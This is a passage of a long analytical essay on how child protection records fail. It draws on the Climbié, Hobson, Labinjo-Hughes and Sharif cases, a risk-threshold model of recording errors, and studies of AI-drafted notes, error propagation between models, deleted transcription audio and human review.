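Dr Simone Forlee found the explanation for Victoria's injuries unconvincing. On the hospital's child protection form, she ticked the box for doctors who wanted more information before committing themselves. Ms Johns, the hospital social worker, took the tick to mean that nobody had suggested deliberate injury and wrote this in a memo to the ward, which turned Forlee's uncertainty into a negative finding. Forlee rang the same morning to report old scars shaped like a belt buckle, and by half past four Johns had referred the case to Haringey, the borough where Victoria was living. The mistake lasted only hours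 because Forlee was still on the case and could supply what the form left out.

### Facts that never met on one page

Brent had received a referral about Victoria before the hospital rang. A Ms Ackah reported serious concerns on 18 June, but social workers did not visit the address until 14 July, the day Victoria went into hospital. The two who went found nobody in, and the only surviving record of their visit is a handwritten note: "Not at this address. Have moved."

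The next day Brent's computer system linked the two referrals. The entry for the hospital's call began "See also", followed by the reference number of the first. Hines did not realise that the number referred to an earlier report. She told the inquiry that knowing about it would have changed her approach entirely. The administrative staff who might have pointed it out were struggling with a backlog, and a new referral took three weeks on average to reach the database. Brent's systems also gave Victoria five different identification numbers, each supposedly unique.

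The hospital's fax was also overlooked. The duty worker who took the call wrote "Please see fax" on the referral form, but Hines never followed this up and so never saw the body map.

At the second hospital, the ward notes mentioned Victoria's earlier admission, and Forlee's form mentioned that another social services department had dealt with the family. Neither fact reached Haringey in time for the meeting on 28 July where social workers and police planned their investigation. Johns did not know that the nurses had been recording incidents that worried them in a separate log. Haringey had told Johns that it did not know the child, although Forlee had rung its out-of-hours team two days earlier. After the meeting, Haringey's file listed 18 actions and Johns's notes listed 12. Haringey's procedures did not entitle her to a copy of the minutes, so she could not discover the difference.

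An audit of any one of these documents for omissions could have missed the problem, because somebody had written each fact down somewhere. A search tool like North Yorkshire's might well have helped Hines by showing her the June referral when she opened the case. It could not have found a fax that nobody had scanned, and it would have had to match different versions of Victoria's name. Both hospitals knew her as Anna, Brent's computer entry gave her surname as Kouro, and Johns's fax to Haringey gave it as Kovao.

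### A label in place of an account

Brent divided its new cases between a "child protection" team and a "child in need" team, the latter named for a legal category of children whose families need help. The label therefore determined who read the file and what they looked for. When Hines and Roper relabelled Victoria a child in need, her case went back to the duty team as mainly a housing matter. Roper expected somebody there to interview Victoria, Kouao and the childminder, but nobody did. The duty manager marked the case as pending, then closed it on 3 September with the words "Client referred to Ealing". Neither borough's papers contain evidence of a properly completed transfer.

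Laming objected that Brent had chosen the label before doing any assessment. He also pointed out that a busy team could relabel a case to pass it to somebody else, so workers could be too quick to understate or overstate its seriousness.

Labels can also discredit the person who reports a concern. Arthur Labinjo-Hughes, aged six, from Solihull, and Star Hobson, aged 16 months, from Bradford, were killed by their parents' partners in 2020. The national review of both cases, chaired by Annie Hudson, found that professionals too often "disregarded" relatives' concerns, according to BBC News' *Star Hobson and Arthur Labinjo-Hughes*.

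Several of Star's relatives and friends reported worries about her during 2020. Her mother and her mother's partner blamed the reports on relatives' dislike of their relationship. In September, her great-grandfather reported bruising. Social workers visited, concluded that his referral was malicious, and closed the case a week before Star died.

Calling a referral "malicious" judges the referrer's motive without recording what they saw. A man who dislikes his granddaughter's partner may still have seen a bruise. The label also changes how people read later reports. Five referrals from one family might suggest a pattern of harm, but if the file calls the first one malicious, the rest look like a feud. A language model summarising such a file could easily keep the label and leave out the bruise, because the label is short and reads like a conclusion. "Great-grandfather reported a bruise; mother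 says he dislikes her partner" is only a little longer, and it lets a manager weigh the two statements separately.

Arthur's grandmother reported bruises on his back in April 2020, and relatives photographed them. Social services staff who visited his home saw a faint bruise, accepted that he had got it in a play fight with another boy, and found no safeguarding concerns. "Faint" may have fairly described what they saw, but the photographs showed much worse bruising. Anyone who read only the account of the visit would picture a minor mark. The record needed to include both the photographs and the account, with the date of each.

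### A history that nobody reread

Sara Sharif was ten when her father, Urfan Sharif, and stepmother, Beinash Batool, murdered her at home in Surrey on 8 August 2023. The Independent's *Social services had concerns about Sara Sharif's care within a week* reports that Surrey County Council first dealt with her parents in 2010, more than two years before her birth. Three sets of family court proceedings followed, and none tested the allegations that her father was physically abusing the children.

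Jane Wonnacott and Russell Wate published their independent safeguarding review of the Sara Sharif case in November 2025. The Transparency Project's *Sara Sharif what we now know from the safeguarding review* (2025), by a barrister who had represented journalists seeking the court papers, sets out their findings.

In the last proceedings, in 2019, Sara's parents agreed that she should live with her father and stepmother. The court received a section 7 report, an account of a child's welfare that a judge can order when parents go to court over where a child should live. According to SSS Learning's *Sara Sharif*, Surrey assigned the report to an inexperienced social worker, and nobody fully reviewed the historical files for it. The report therefore lacked "vital information and analysis", as BBC News' *Lack of trust and racism concerns* put it. Cafcass, the service that advises family courts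 in England, had raised the father's history of domestic abuse but recommended that the children stay with him until further checks were complete.

The gap in the report was more dangerous because the parents agreed. When parents disagree, each has a reason to challenge a report that flatters the other. Sara's mother, who was Polish, hardly ever had an interpreter, and the reviewers found that this made it harder for her to be heard in the 2019 case. She was the person most likely to have known what the report left out, but she would have had difficulty pointing it out. The reviewers recommended that whoever writes a section 7 report should always receive Cafcass's letter about risks to the child, and that councils should check these reports as carefully as the documents they prepare for care proceedings.

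The history recorded that Sharif had attended a group programme for perpetrators of domestic abuse, a reassuring entry that deserved particular suspicion. The reviewers found that professionals assumed attendance was enough and relied on his own account of having completed the programme. Even a certificate would have shown only that he attended the sessions. Nobody had set out what needed to change in his behaviour, or how anyone would know if it had. As with the father who claimed to have stopped drinking, the entry omitted the words "father said".

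Zen Educate's *Children's safeguarding case study* reports that in March 2023 Sara Sharif's school noticed three bruises on her face and a change in her manner, and referred her to the council. Woking News & Mail's *Safeguarding report exposes catalogue of failings before Sara Sharif's murder* reports that council staff rated the referral amber, made no police checks and did not go back to the school. They telephoned her father, accepted his explanation and took no further action. The reviewers criticised them for failing to compare different people's accounts and for not responding to bruising accompanied by inconsistent explanations.

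Sara's father then withdrew her from school to educate her at home. Surrey's own practice was to offer a visit within ten days, but this did not happen. Council staff tried to visit on 7 August, the day before Sara died, but went to an address the family had left.

The 2019 report may have contributed to the decision in 2023. A screening worker who reads in the file that a court agreed to a child living with her father has some reason to believe him on the telephone. But the published findings don't establish whether the screening staff read the report, and the school's referral alone was enough to justify a closer look. Starkey (2026), in *Damning Sara Sharif report which could have saved her life being hidden*, wrote in May that the council was refusing to publish a report on domestic abuse by Sara's father because of his data protection rights. Without it, nobody outside the agencies can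 compare the original evidence with how later workers interpreted it.

The reviewers' twelfth recommendation asks agencies to write a closing summary when their work with a family ends, and to explore whether digital and AI tools could help staff assess information. A good closing summary would have put the father's history on one page for the staff who took the school's call. But a summary drafted from the most recent assessments rather than the older court files could have described a parent who had completed a programme and won the court's approval. An AI model could write either version fluently, so someone would still have to decide how far back in the records it should go.

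### The Integrated Children's System

England has already tried to fix its children's records with software. The government was planning the Integrated Children's System, a national specification for electronic records, before Laming reported, and councils introduced it over the following years. It set standard forms for each stage of a case and deadlines for completing them, with an initial assessment due within seven working days and a fuller "core" assessment within 35. The idea was reasonable given what had happened in Brent. If every worker filled in the same boxes on one system, a manager should be able to see what was missing and a file should be harder to lose.

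*When Policy O'erleaps Itself* (2010), by Sue White, David Wastell, Karen Broadhurst and Chris Hall, examined how social workers used the system. They found that the forms broke a family's story into separate fields, so a reader had to open many screens to work out what had happened and in what order. The system also kept a separate record for each child, so a worker had to enter much of the same history four times for a family with four children, which encouraged copying and pasting. Deadlines encouraged shortcuts too, because the system could measure whether an assessment was on time but not how good it was. Social workers reported spending between 60% and 80% of their time at a computer.

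Eileen Munro's government-commissioned review of child protection reached similar conclusions in 2011. She recommended abolishing the split between initial and core assessments and its deadlines, and ending the national requirements for assessment forms and IT systems. She also argued that a recording system must keep a narrative of the family, which completed boxes do not provide.

This research relied largely on observing and interviewing social workers. It shows convincingly how the forms changed their work, but it did not measure whether those changes led them to miss more children in danger. Computer work and paperwork still took up well over half of their working week after the system's national rules ended, according to the British Association of Social Workers survey mentioned at the start.

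AI drafting could undo some of the harm, since a language model can turn scattered entries back into a continuous account in seconds. But a manager can see an empty box and ask why nobody filled it in, whereas someone reading a continuous account may not notice that it never mentions whether anyone spoke to the child.

### Hindsight, workload and false alarms

Inquiries look only at cases that ended terribly, which limits what they can prove about records. Suppose the doctors in one city write 1,000 brief letters ruling out abuse, and 990 of the letters are right. An inquiry opens when one of the other ten children dies, and it finds that the letter was short and gave no reasons for its conclusion. The other 999 letters may have been just as short. Inquiries can show how a poor record led to a bad decision, but not how often poor records do so, or how many children came to no harm despite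 them. Estimating those numbers would require a sample of files from ordinary cases.

Everyone who judges such a case knows how it ended. Laming acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, but argued that Victoria's case was different because the services had so many chances to act. Counsel to the inquiry listed 12, and others emerged from the evidence. The notes of 14 July 1999 are a better answer to the hindsight objection, because Ajayi-Obe suspected abuse that day, when nobody knew what would happen. Dr Rhys Beynon, the casualty doctor who saw Victoria first, also suspected it, and was worried enough to go up to the ward the next day and ask about her. Hindsight is a more serious problem for the testimony about what would have made a difference. Hines said the earlier referral would have changed everything. She may have believed it, but after a child's death few people would tell a public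 inquiry that they would have ignored a warning.

Overwork may also cause poor records. Beynon noticed many wounds and did not write them down, partly because casualty doctors had to ration their time. Laming described the agencies as underfunded and inadequately staffed, though he also said they used scarce resources badly. Reder and Duncan (2004), in *Making the Most of the Victoria Climbie Inquiry Report*, argue that previous inquiries had identified the need for better training, practice and resources, and that nobody had adequately acted on them. If overwork caused both the poor notes and the bad decisions, better notes alone would not have saved many children.

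Overload explains much of what went wrong, which supports the case for tools that save time, but it explains some failures better than others. Ajayi-Obe wrote seven pages while on call. Her body map reached Brent the same afternoon, but the decision-makers did not look at it. If an AI tool had helped Beynon write a fuller note, Brent would have left that unread too, unless the tool also gave somebody the time to read it.

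A record that overstates the danger a family poses can also do serious harm. Roper told the inquiry that Brent classified a large number of cases as child protection when the family only needed an assessment of what help to provide. Victoria's police protection began with a hasty reading of a referral. Hines and a police officer agreed to the protection by telephone, without seeing the child or assessing whether Kouao was likely to remove her, and Laming thought they could safely have waited. Victoria was in danger, but the same haste could have separated a child from a harmless parent.

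In 1987, two paediatricians in Cleveland, in north-east England, diagnosed sexual abuse in more than 100 children within a few months. They relied heavily on a single physical sign, and social workers removed many of the children from home. Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, the judge who led the inquiry, reported in 1988 that the sign was grounds for suspicion and further investigation but did not prove abuse by itself. Most of the children had gone home by then. Cleveland was mainly a failure of medical judgment and of cooperation between agencies, and bad records were a smaller part of it. But social workers there acted on a diagnosis without testing the evidence for it, just as Hines did when she asked the police to lift Victoria's protection. In both cases, a second medical opinion before anyone acted might have led to a different decision.

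## How an error changes the next reader's judgment

A social worker who reads "scabies" in a hospital letter will think a child safer than one who reads "scars shaped like a belt buckle". The difference matters if it changes what the social worker does. An error can greatly change their estimate of the danger without changing their decision, but even a slight change in the estimate can lead them to close the case.

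### A threshold for acting

Suppose a screening worker orders a visit whenever she puts the chance of serious harm to a child at 15% or more. Out of 1,000 referrals like the one on her screen, 50 concern dangerous homes and 950 concern safe ones, so she starts at 5%. She then reads that the family's six-year-old boy hides in a wardrobe when his mother's former partner comes round. Say children do this in 60% of the dangerous homes and 10% of the safe ones. That makes 30 dangerous homes and 95 safe ones, so she now puts the chance at 30 out of 125, or 24%, and orders the visit.

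Odds give the same answer with less arithmetic. They compare the chance that a home is dangerous with the chance that it is safe, so 5% means odds of 1 to 19. A fact multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how common the fact is in dangerous homes divided by how common it is in safe ones:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The wardrobe detail has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the odds to 6 to 19, a probability of 24%. If the draft softened the detail to "He can be shy with visitors," the ratio might be only 2, because plenty of children in safe homes are shy.

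| Wording in the file | Likelihood ratio | Worker's estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| He hides in a wardrobe when the man comes round | 6 | 24% | Visit |
| He can be shy with visitors | 2 | 9.5% | No visit |
| Nothing about the boy | 1 | 5% | No visit |

If a tool invents the wardrobe detail in a note about a safe family, the worker reaches the same 24% estimate and orders an unnecessary visit, which is a false alarm. When the detail is true and the tool softens or omits it, the note gives the worker false reassurance.

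In this model, an error changes the decision if the faithful record and the faulty one put the reader on opposite sides of the threshold. This depends on the rest of the file as much as on the error. Omitting the wardrobe changes the decision only if the worker's estimate of the risk without it is between about 2.9% and 15%. Below that range, she would not visit even if the record mentioned the wardrobe, and above it she would visit anyway. The softened version changes the decision over a narrower range, from 2.9% to 8.1%.

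The effect of an error also depends on the decision. A 15% threshold for a visit makes sense for someone who thinks missing a dangerous home is about 5.7 times as bad as a needless visit (85 ÷ 15). Wrongly taking a child from home does far more harm than a needless visit, so the threshold for removal should be much higher. An error that raises the estimated risk enough to trigger a visit may still leave it far below the threshold for removal.

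Errors that seem harmless when assessed separately can together change a decision. Suppose the file has two other facts instead of the wardrobe, each with a ratio of 3: the former partner stayed overnight, and the mother stopped answering her domestic abuse worker's calls. Together they bring the estimate to 32%. If a draft softens one of them to a ratio of 1.5, the estimate is 19% and the visit still goes ahead. If it softens both, the estimate falls to 11% and no visit takes place.

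Multiplying like this is valid only if each fact adds evidence of its own. A grandmother's one remark about the wardrobe may appear in a visit note and again in a later summary. A reader who mistakes the two entries for two reports would multiply by 6 twice and reach 65%.

An omission can even lower the worker's estimate below 5%, if she takes the fact that the note doesn't mention hiding as a sign that the boy doesn't hide. Of the 1,000 homes, 20 dangerous ones and 855 safe ones have no child who hides, so her estimate falls to 2.3% (20 of 875).

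People who screen referrals don't formally calculate risk, and their estimates of it are poor. In a survey by the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care (WWCSC, 2020), participants predicted the outcomes of referrals only slightly better than chance. The files may be part of the reason. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on risk assessment scores and caseworkers' notes, but neither source enabled them to predict how children who did not return to their birth parents would leave care. Readers whose estimates vary widely have no sharp threshold for ordering a visit, so an error that lowers the correct estimate from 24% to 16% will still stop some of them from ordering one. The model is most useful for working out which errors deserve attention, and it can't predict what a particular worker will do.

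### Which error lasts longer

False reassurance may do more damage than a false alarm because it is harder to discover. A worker whose risk estimate is wrongly raised to 24% visits the home and sees nothing worrying. If such a visit is five times as common in safe homes as in dangerous ones, her estimate drops back to about 6%, and she can close the case on better grounds. If a worker closes the case because her estimate was wrongly lowered to 5%, she ends the visits and phone calls that could have exposed the mistake, and the error lasts until somebody refers the family again.

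The referral stays in the file as history even after an uneventful visit, so the assumption behind this argument, that the visit clears the family's name, is doubtful. In *Perceived social risk in medical decision-making for physical child abuse* (Keenan, Campbell and colleagues, 2017), American paediatricians who specialise in child abuse rated the social risk in their own cases from 1 to 100. Ratings averaged 15.1 points higher when a note mentioned that child protection services had dealt with the family before, the largest increase for any social detail. The researchers did not adjust this figure for other differences between families, and some of those families may have been more dangerous, but a dismissed false alarm would look much the same in a note.

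Suppose the next screening worker in the model gives an old, closed referral a ratio of 2. This raises her starting estimate from 5% to 9.5%. A weak new fact, also with a ratio of 2, then raises it to 17%, which is high enough for a visit. Without the old false alarm, the same fact would have left her estimate below the threshold.

A false alarm that leads to removal may be especially hard to reverse. In the first part of the vignette study *In and out of home care decisions*, 60.9% of respondents chose to leave a child with the parents. In the second part, 94% chose to keep the child in foster care. These percentages are not directly comparable because the two parts concern different points in the child's life. Respondents' explanations are more informative because they show that people tended to interpret information selectively to support views they already held. If an invented fact had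 led to the child's removal, this tendency would help keep the child in care.

An agency's attention can harm a family even if no child is removed. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), Moon, Tamura and colleagues worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried about staying involved with some families for too long. Long involvement kept workers from others who needed them, and the agency regarded it as intrusive and stressful for families. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) goes further, concluding from caseworkers' notes that the child welfare system puts families at significant risk and watches parents too closely. Each extra visit also gives someone another chance to record something worrying.

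Which error lasts longer is an empirical question. It depends on how often a family whose case was wrongly closed is referred again, and on how much weight the next reader gives to an alarm that a colleague has already dismissed.

### Experiments with human readers

The format of a number can change a decision about danger. *Communicating Violence Risk* recounts a 2000 study in which Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor found that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like this one would be violent than if they read that violence was "20% likely". The two statements mean the same, and the suggested explanation is that people are easier to picture than percentages. If that is right, describing a hand on a throat as "a physical altercation" could affect a reader's judgment beyond the loss of information, because the softened wording is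 also harder to picture.

A later experiment at an American teaching hospital tested the effect of a whole note's tone. Researchers randomly gave 413 medical students and residents (doctors in training) one of two notes about an invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who comes to the emergency department in severe pain. The medical facts were identical. In the neutral note, the man "still has 10/10 pain" and is not tolerating his oxygen mask, while in the other he insists that his pain is "still a 10" and refuses the mask.

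Readers of the stigmatising note liked the patient less, scoring 20.3 on an attitude scale from 7 to 35, against 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. Residents who had read the stigmatising note also chose less aggressive pain treatment for him, scoring 4.7 against 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7. That gap is a modest 12% of the scale, but it could mean a weaker drug or a longer wait for a man in severe pain.

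The experiment did not isolate wording completely, because some of the roughly 20 differences between the notes were gratuitous details, such as the girlfriend's shoes on the bed. In an earlier experiment that changed much less, doctors who read about a "substance abuser" were more likely to hold the person responsible and to favour punitive measures than doctors who read about someone with "a substance use disorder".

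More than half the readers of the stigmatising note thought its writer had a negative attitude to the patient, and many could point to the phrases responsible. They did so only after making their own judgments, so being able to spot slanted language evidently doesn't protect a reader from it. Readers also disagreed about whether quoting the patient showed empathy or cast doubt on him. A social worker who records a mother's exact words should therefore make clear why they are in quotation marks.

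The study by Keenan and colleagues was closer to child protection, and it changed facts as well as tone. Thirty-two paediatricians supplied notes on real children under four with head injuries or broken bones. The researchers took 102 of these cases and reversed all the social details, but kept the injuries, the explanation for them and the medical findings the same. A mother who worked in a convenience store, had little support and had once been treated for depression might become an accountant with a helpful friend and no history of depression. Other paediatricians from the group then read the cases without knowing the originals.

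The diagnosis changed in 40.2% of cases. In 12.7% of cases it reversed, from probable abuse to probably not abuse or the other way around, and the remaining changes were into or out of "indeterminate". Experts also disagree about unaltered notes, so Keenan and colleagues checked how often reviewers of those notes differed from the doctor who had seen the child. Reviewers differed in 11% of the cases that the doctor had called probable abuse and 23% of those called probably not abuse, but complete reversals were below 3% in both groups. Disagreement between experts therefore explains a fair part of the 40.2% that changed, but little of the 12.7% that reversed.

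An AI draft is unlikely to reverse every social detail in a note, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to the effect of a typical error. The researchers also left out cases where the doctor had been more than 90% certain. In a small earlier pilot on severe injuries with no plausible cause except abuse, doctors who read the notes without the social details were about as certain as doctors who had them (95.3 against 94.5 out of 100). This fits the threshold model, in which a wrong detail matters most when the rest of the evidence is balanced.

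The same paediatricians' notes suggest that ordinary facts may not be safe to leave out. In the constructed home visit, the baby's up-to-date vaccinations counted as one of the 16 facts with no bearing on risk. In the paediatricians' notes, a single routine, reassuring fact like this was associated with a risk rating 9.5 points lower, after adjustment for the family's other characteristics. A positive description of the family was associated with a rating 15.7 points lower, without that adjustment. These are correlations, but they suggest that adding warm descriptions to a draft, like the "unwavering dedication" found in Victoria, could reassure a reader even if all the facts are correct.

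The evidence from social workers is less dramatic than the evidence from doctors. In the foster care vignettes, the details that the researchers varied had no statistically significant effect on decisions. Respondents may have based their view of the case on everything else in it, so that changing a single detail made little difference. *Framing Family Risk in Child Protection* (2026) used a design better suited to studying drafting errors. It was a randomised survey of 411 social workers that varied how the story of a case was told and asked about the risk to the children and the family's strengths.

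### When the next reader is a model

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested what language models do with a doubtful statement that another model has left in the record. The study used notes from 300 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a research archive that predates AI drafting. In each record, a model first rephrased a passage from a doctor's or nurse's note without changing its meaning. It then wrote a second version that added a possible diagnosis found nowhere else in the record, described as neither confirmed nor ruled out.

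A different model, the reader, used each version of the whole record to write an account of the hospital stay for the discharge summary. Both versions contained the same AI-written passage and differed only in the added diagnosis. Liu and colleagues counted the diagnosis as passed on only if it appeared in the account based on the altered record and not in the other account.

The study's main reader, Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, passed on 24.6% of the added diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. The difference was not statistically significant. Five other models passed on 5.8% to 31.2% of the related diagnoses and 2.5% to 23.9% of the unrelated ones. The seventh reader also did the scoring, so it took no part in this test. The rates come from fewer than 300 admissions, with 171 to 179 related pairs and 243 to 252 unrelated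 ones.

As instructed, the readers nearly always kept the diagnosis tentative, changing it to a confirmed one in at most 0.6% of pairs. But even a tentative diagnosis can lead to tests for the patient.

Ordinary quality scores did not detect the error. Liu and colleagues measured how closely each account resembled the hospital doctor's version, and had a model rate its accuracy, coverage and overall usefulness. Two of the 70 comparisons between altered and unaltered records showed a detectable difference, fewer than the three or four expected by chance, and both differences were tiny. One added phrase barely changes a page of text. The two models rated most accurate on the original records also repeated the most added diagnoses, possibly because a model that picks up more of what is in the notes also picks up more of the mistakes.

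A clinician on the research team checked 24 pairs without knowing which account came from the altered record. The clinician and the scoring model agreed on 22 of them about whether the diagnosis had been passed on, so the counts are probably sound. The planted errors themselves were less convincing. The clinician judged only 14 of the 24 to be possibilities that the record truly didn't support, and thought most of the others reasonable. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and five of those seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. (Half of the 24 pairs were chosen because the diagnosis had been passed on, so seven in 14 is not an error rate.)

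The planted diagnoses were also somewhat artificial, since about 95% used the official title from the hospital coding system, which is not how doctors usually write. When a different model wrote the additions, the main reader passed on only 10.2% and 8.3%, probably because that model's additions were much shorter. All the readers were models that a hospital could run on its own computers, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

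A rate of one in four can still matter a great deal in a long file, because the doubtful sentence stays there and every new summary may repeat it. If four summaries each had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating it, the chance that at least one did would be 68%. A case conference that received that summary and the original note might then count one model's guess as two pieces of evidence.

AI summaries did harm even when nobody had planted an error in them. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the same records and compared the results with records padded to the same length with text copied from the human notes. When the summaries made up a quarter of the record, the share of the main reader's statements supported by the doctor's own account fell by 3.7 percentage points. Most of the additional unsupported statements concerned matters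 the doctor had left out, rather than contradicting the doctor. Repetition may have made those matters look important. The AI phrasing was not the cause, since copied notes that a model had only reworded did no detectable harm. The effect was about half as large as the normal variation between two runs on the same record, but it appeared in all seven readers. Tools that build assessments from earlier AI notes, as Beam's Reports module can, create similar conditions.

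Researchers also use models to pick out risk factors from child welfare records. Qi, Perron and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance*, tested this on summaries of Michigan investigations. A small model that reasons before it answers agreed almost perfectly with the reference labels on substance problems (kappa 0.93) and opioids (0.96), but less well on domestic violence (0.74), where larger models reached 0.85.

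These scores compare a model's reading of a summary with an expert's labels, which are based on the same summary. If a caseworker's draft had described a strangling as "an argument", the expert and the model could both conclude that the file contained no domestic violence, and the test would count the model's answer as correct.

Softened wording also removes the detail that such models need. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) identified the drugs mentioned in investigation records using a smaller version of the model that writes the barring service's summaries. When the model reported alcohol, cannabis, opioids, stimulants or sedatives, an expert agreed 92% to 100% of the time. But some records mentioned a substance problem and the model could not name the substance. The expert read 100 of these records,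 and 92 contained only general terms such as "drug use". A draft that replaces "methamphetamine" with "substance use" would put a family's record in that group. The researchers also found that experts and models could reasonably disagree about second-hand wording, such as a neighbour's "concerns" about "possible drug use". Softened drafts tend to contain phrases of this kind.

The way researchers combine a model's answers can make a case look better or worse than it is. In *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks*, Stoll, Perron and colleagues (2026) had models judge from Swiss child protection reports whether parents cooperated with social workers. The best model matched the experts' agreed answer 78% of the time with three separate answers, and 89% of the time after the researchers merged "cooperated" with "no evidence" because even the experts struggled to tell them apart.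 Under the merged scheme, a report that omits a father's missed appointments puts him in the same group as a father who attended them all. A single report of non-cooperation also marks the whole case, however many later reports describe a helpful parent, so one invented refusal would count against the parent permanently. The study uses the results only as statistics, so this does no harm to individual families, but an agency that used the same labels to screen cases would have both problems.

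The Canadian project was closer to daily casework. Moon and colleagues used a language model to find signs in the notes that a family was meeting the goals in its service plan, which could help workers notice gaps in their work. The model missed developments that a trained social worker would have recognised as important. Such a model could easily count "Mother has agreed to attend a parenting course" as progress, even if she had never agreed to it.

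### From the record to the child

Two trials in American child protection measured how changing what staff read affected children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave some of the workers who allocate investigations access to an algorithm's assessment, and child injuries fell by 29%. In Northampton County, supervisors received a computed risk score alongside the usual records for a randomised share of 4,752 referrals. According to *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, the score led to more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment.

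Both trials added a score to the existing records and did not change the notes. Most research on AI drafting, including the council pilots and the studies of notes and summaries, has not followed an AI-drafted record as far as a decision about a child, or an injury that somebody prevented or missed.

Such a study would have to be large. If half of Northampton's referrals had come with AI-drafted notes, and 1% of those notes had contained an error that changed the decision, about 24 families would have been affected. Few of their children would have come to serious harm within the 14 months of the trial, so a count of injuries might have shown no difference.

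## Whether human review catches the errors

Councils and suppliers have the same answer to most of the errors described so far: a worker reads every draft, corrects it and signs it. If that works, a tool's error rate matters much less, because most of the errors never reach the file. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The reviewer remembers the conversation, or can consult the recording or documents.
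2. She has time to check the draft, and uses it.
3. She notices omissions, softened wording and fabricated details.
4. She corrects them before anybody relies on the record.

An error stays out of the file only if all four conditions hold. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, workers would remove about 41% of errors (0.8⁴) and leave about 59%. In practice, failures will tend to coincide, because a worker with no time to check also notices less. Busy teams would then leave more errors than less busy ones.

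### Memory and the deleted recording

A worker who checks the draft on the day of a visit usually remembers enough to catch its errors. If she saw a mother pull down her sleeve to hide a bruise, she will notice that the draft doesn't mention it. The worker's memory fades with each day she puts off the check, and a manager or judge who reads the note later has no memory of the visit to compare it with.

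In September 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE warned that some AI transcription tools can invent text and then delete the recording that would disprove it. According to Hilborne, JUSTICE's deputy legal director, Ellen Lefley, argued that language models help to fill the gaps where audio is poor or contains long silences, which makes the text more plausible but fabrications more likely. She said some tools also delete the audio within 30 days as standard. The recording could quickly settle a dispute over an invented sentence, because it would contain only silence or noise at that point, but it will have been deleted by the time the dispute reaches a court.

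A family court in England can make a care order only if the council meets the "threshold", a legal test of significant harm. Suppose, as in Lefley's example, that the council's evidence for this includes a note that a parent spoke of suicide, and the parent says "I didn't say that." Lefley calls the missing audio "potentially a fatal flaw" in the safeguards, because the court can't tell whether the note or the parent is right.

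Thirty days is short compared with the length of family court cases. Care proceedings should by law finish within 26 weeks, and many take longer. If a social worker records a visit in the week that proceedings begin, the recording is deleted about five months before that deadline under a 30-day limit, and about two months before it under Newcastle's 120-day limit.

By the time she gives evidence, the social worker has only her memory and a note that she signed but did not write. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) points out that she may have trouble recognising an AI-written account of the meeting, especially if she didn't review it at the time. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read, so a note in her own words would probably help her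 remember more of the meeting.

Handwritten notes also have no recording to back them up, and courts have long weighed them against a parent's denial. But the author of a handwritten note can say she wrote down what she heard, while a worker who approved an AI draft may be able to say only that she saw nothing wrong with it at the time. A barrister could reasonably treat that as much weaker evidence.

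Deleting the authoritative recording can also help a dishonest parent. A parent who did talk about suicide can deny it, knowing that no such recording exists. Lefley calls this the "liar's dividend", the advantage that liars gain when people know that records can be false.

The police and the Crown Prosecution Service already have a joint procedure for AI transcription in criminal work, which stresses keeping the original audio. Lefley thinks it unrealistic to expect suppliers to change their tools unprompted. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, regulators and families to agree standards for family cases. Those standards would have to weigh the need for audio against privacy and the cost of storage. One compromise would be to suspend deletion as soon as a council starts to consider going to court. By then, the recordings of the first visits might already be gone, and those visits are often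 what led the council to consider court.

Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court* reports that some parents make their own recordings because they distrust social workers or want evidence for later proceedings. The Family Justice Council's guidance warns that covert recording poses risks to children, and suggests that agencies develop policies for offering to record openly. Without such a policy, a council could record a visit and delete the audio on schedule, leaving a parent's recording as the only surviving one.

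### Time to check

The social workers the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed spent from a few minutes to an hour or more checking a draft. That range must partly reflect the length of the visits, but it also reflects different ideas of what a check involves. CASCAIDr concluded that keeping a "human in the loop" is itself work, which "absorbs scarce capacity" and varies in quality.

Medical studies give a rough idea of how long a thorough check takes. In simulations that *For the record* summarises, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared AI summaries with their sources, marked important content that was missing and edited the summaries. Without help from software, each review took an average of 11.4 minutes. The sources were consultation transcripts, which averaged 52 sentences across the full collection,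 and hospital records, which averaged 115.

Even if every document had been one of the longer ones, the clinicians would have worked through only about ten sentences a minute. An hour's home visit of 9,000 words contains about 600 sentences of 15 words each, so checking it at that pace would take an hour. A social worker who finishes in five minutes has read the draft and compared it with what she remembers. That may be enough on the afternoon of a simple visit, but it misses any errors about things she has already forgotten.

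An hour-long check would also use up much of the time the tools save. Kent's practitioners reported saving an average of seven hours a week, enough for seven such checks. A council that uses those hours for extra cases leaves time only for quick checks, whatever its policy requires.

Doctors also vary widely in how much AI-scribe documentation they correct. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British GPs who used these tools. Of these, 41% corrected nearly all the documentation, while 16% corrected a tenth of it or less. The second group may have better tools, lower standards or patients with simpler problems, but the survey can't show which.

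### Which errors reviewers notice

Review can remove many errors. *For the record* cites research in which it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, which helps the reviewer find it, whereas a language model's sentences usually make sense even when they are wrong.

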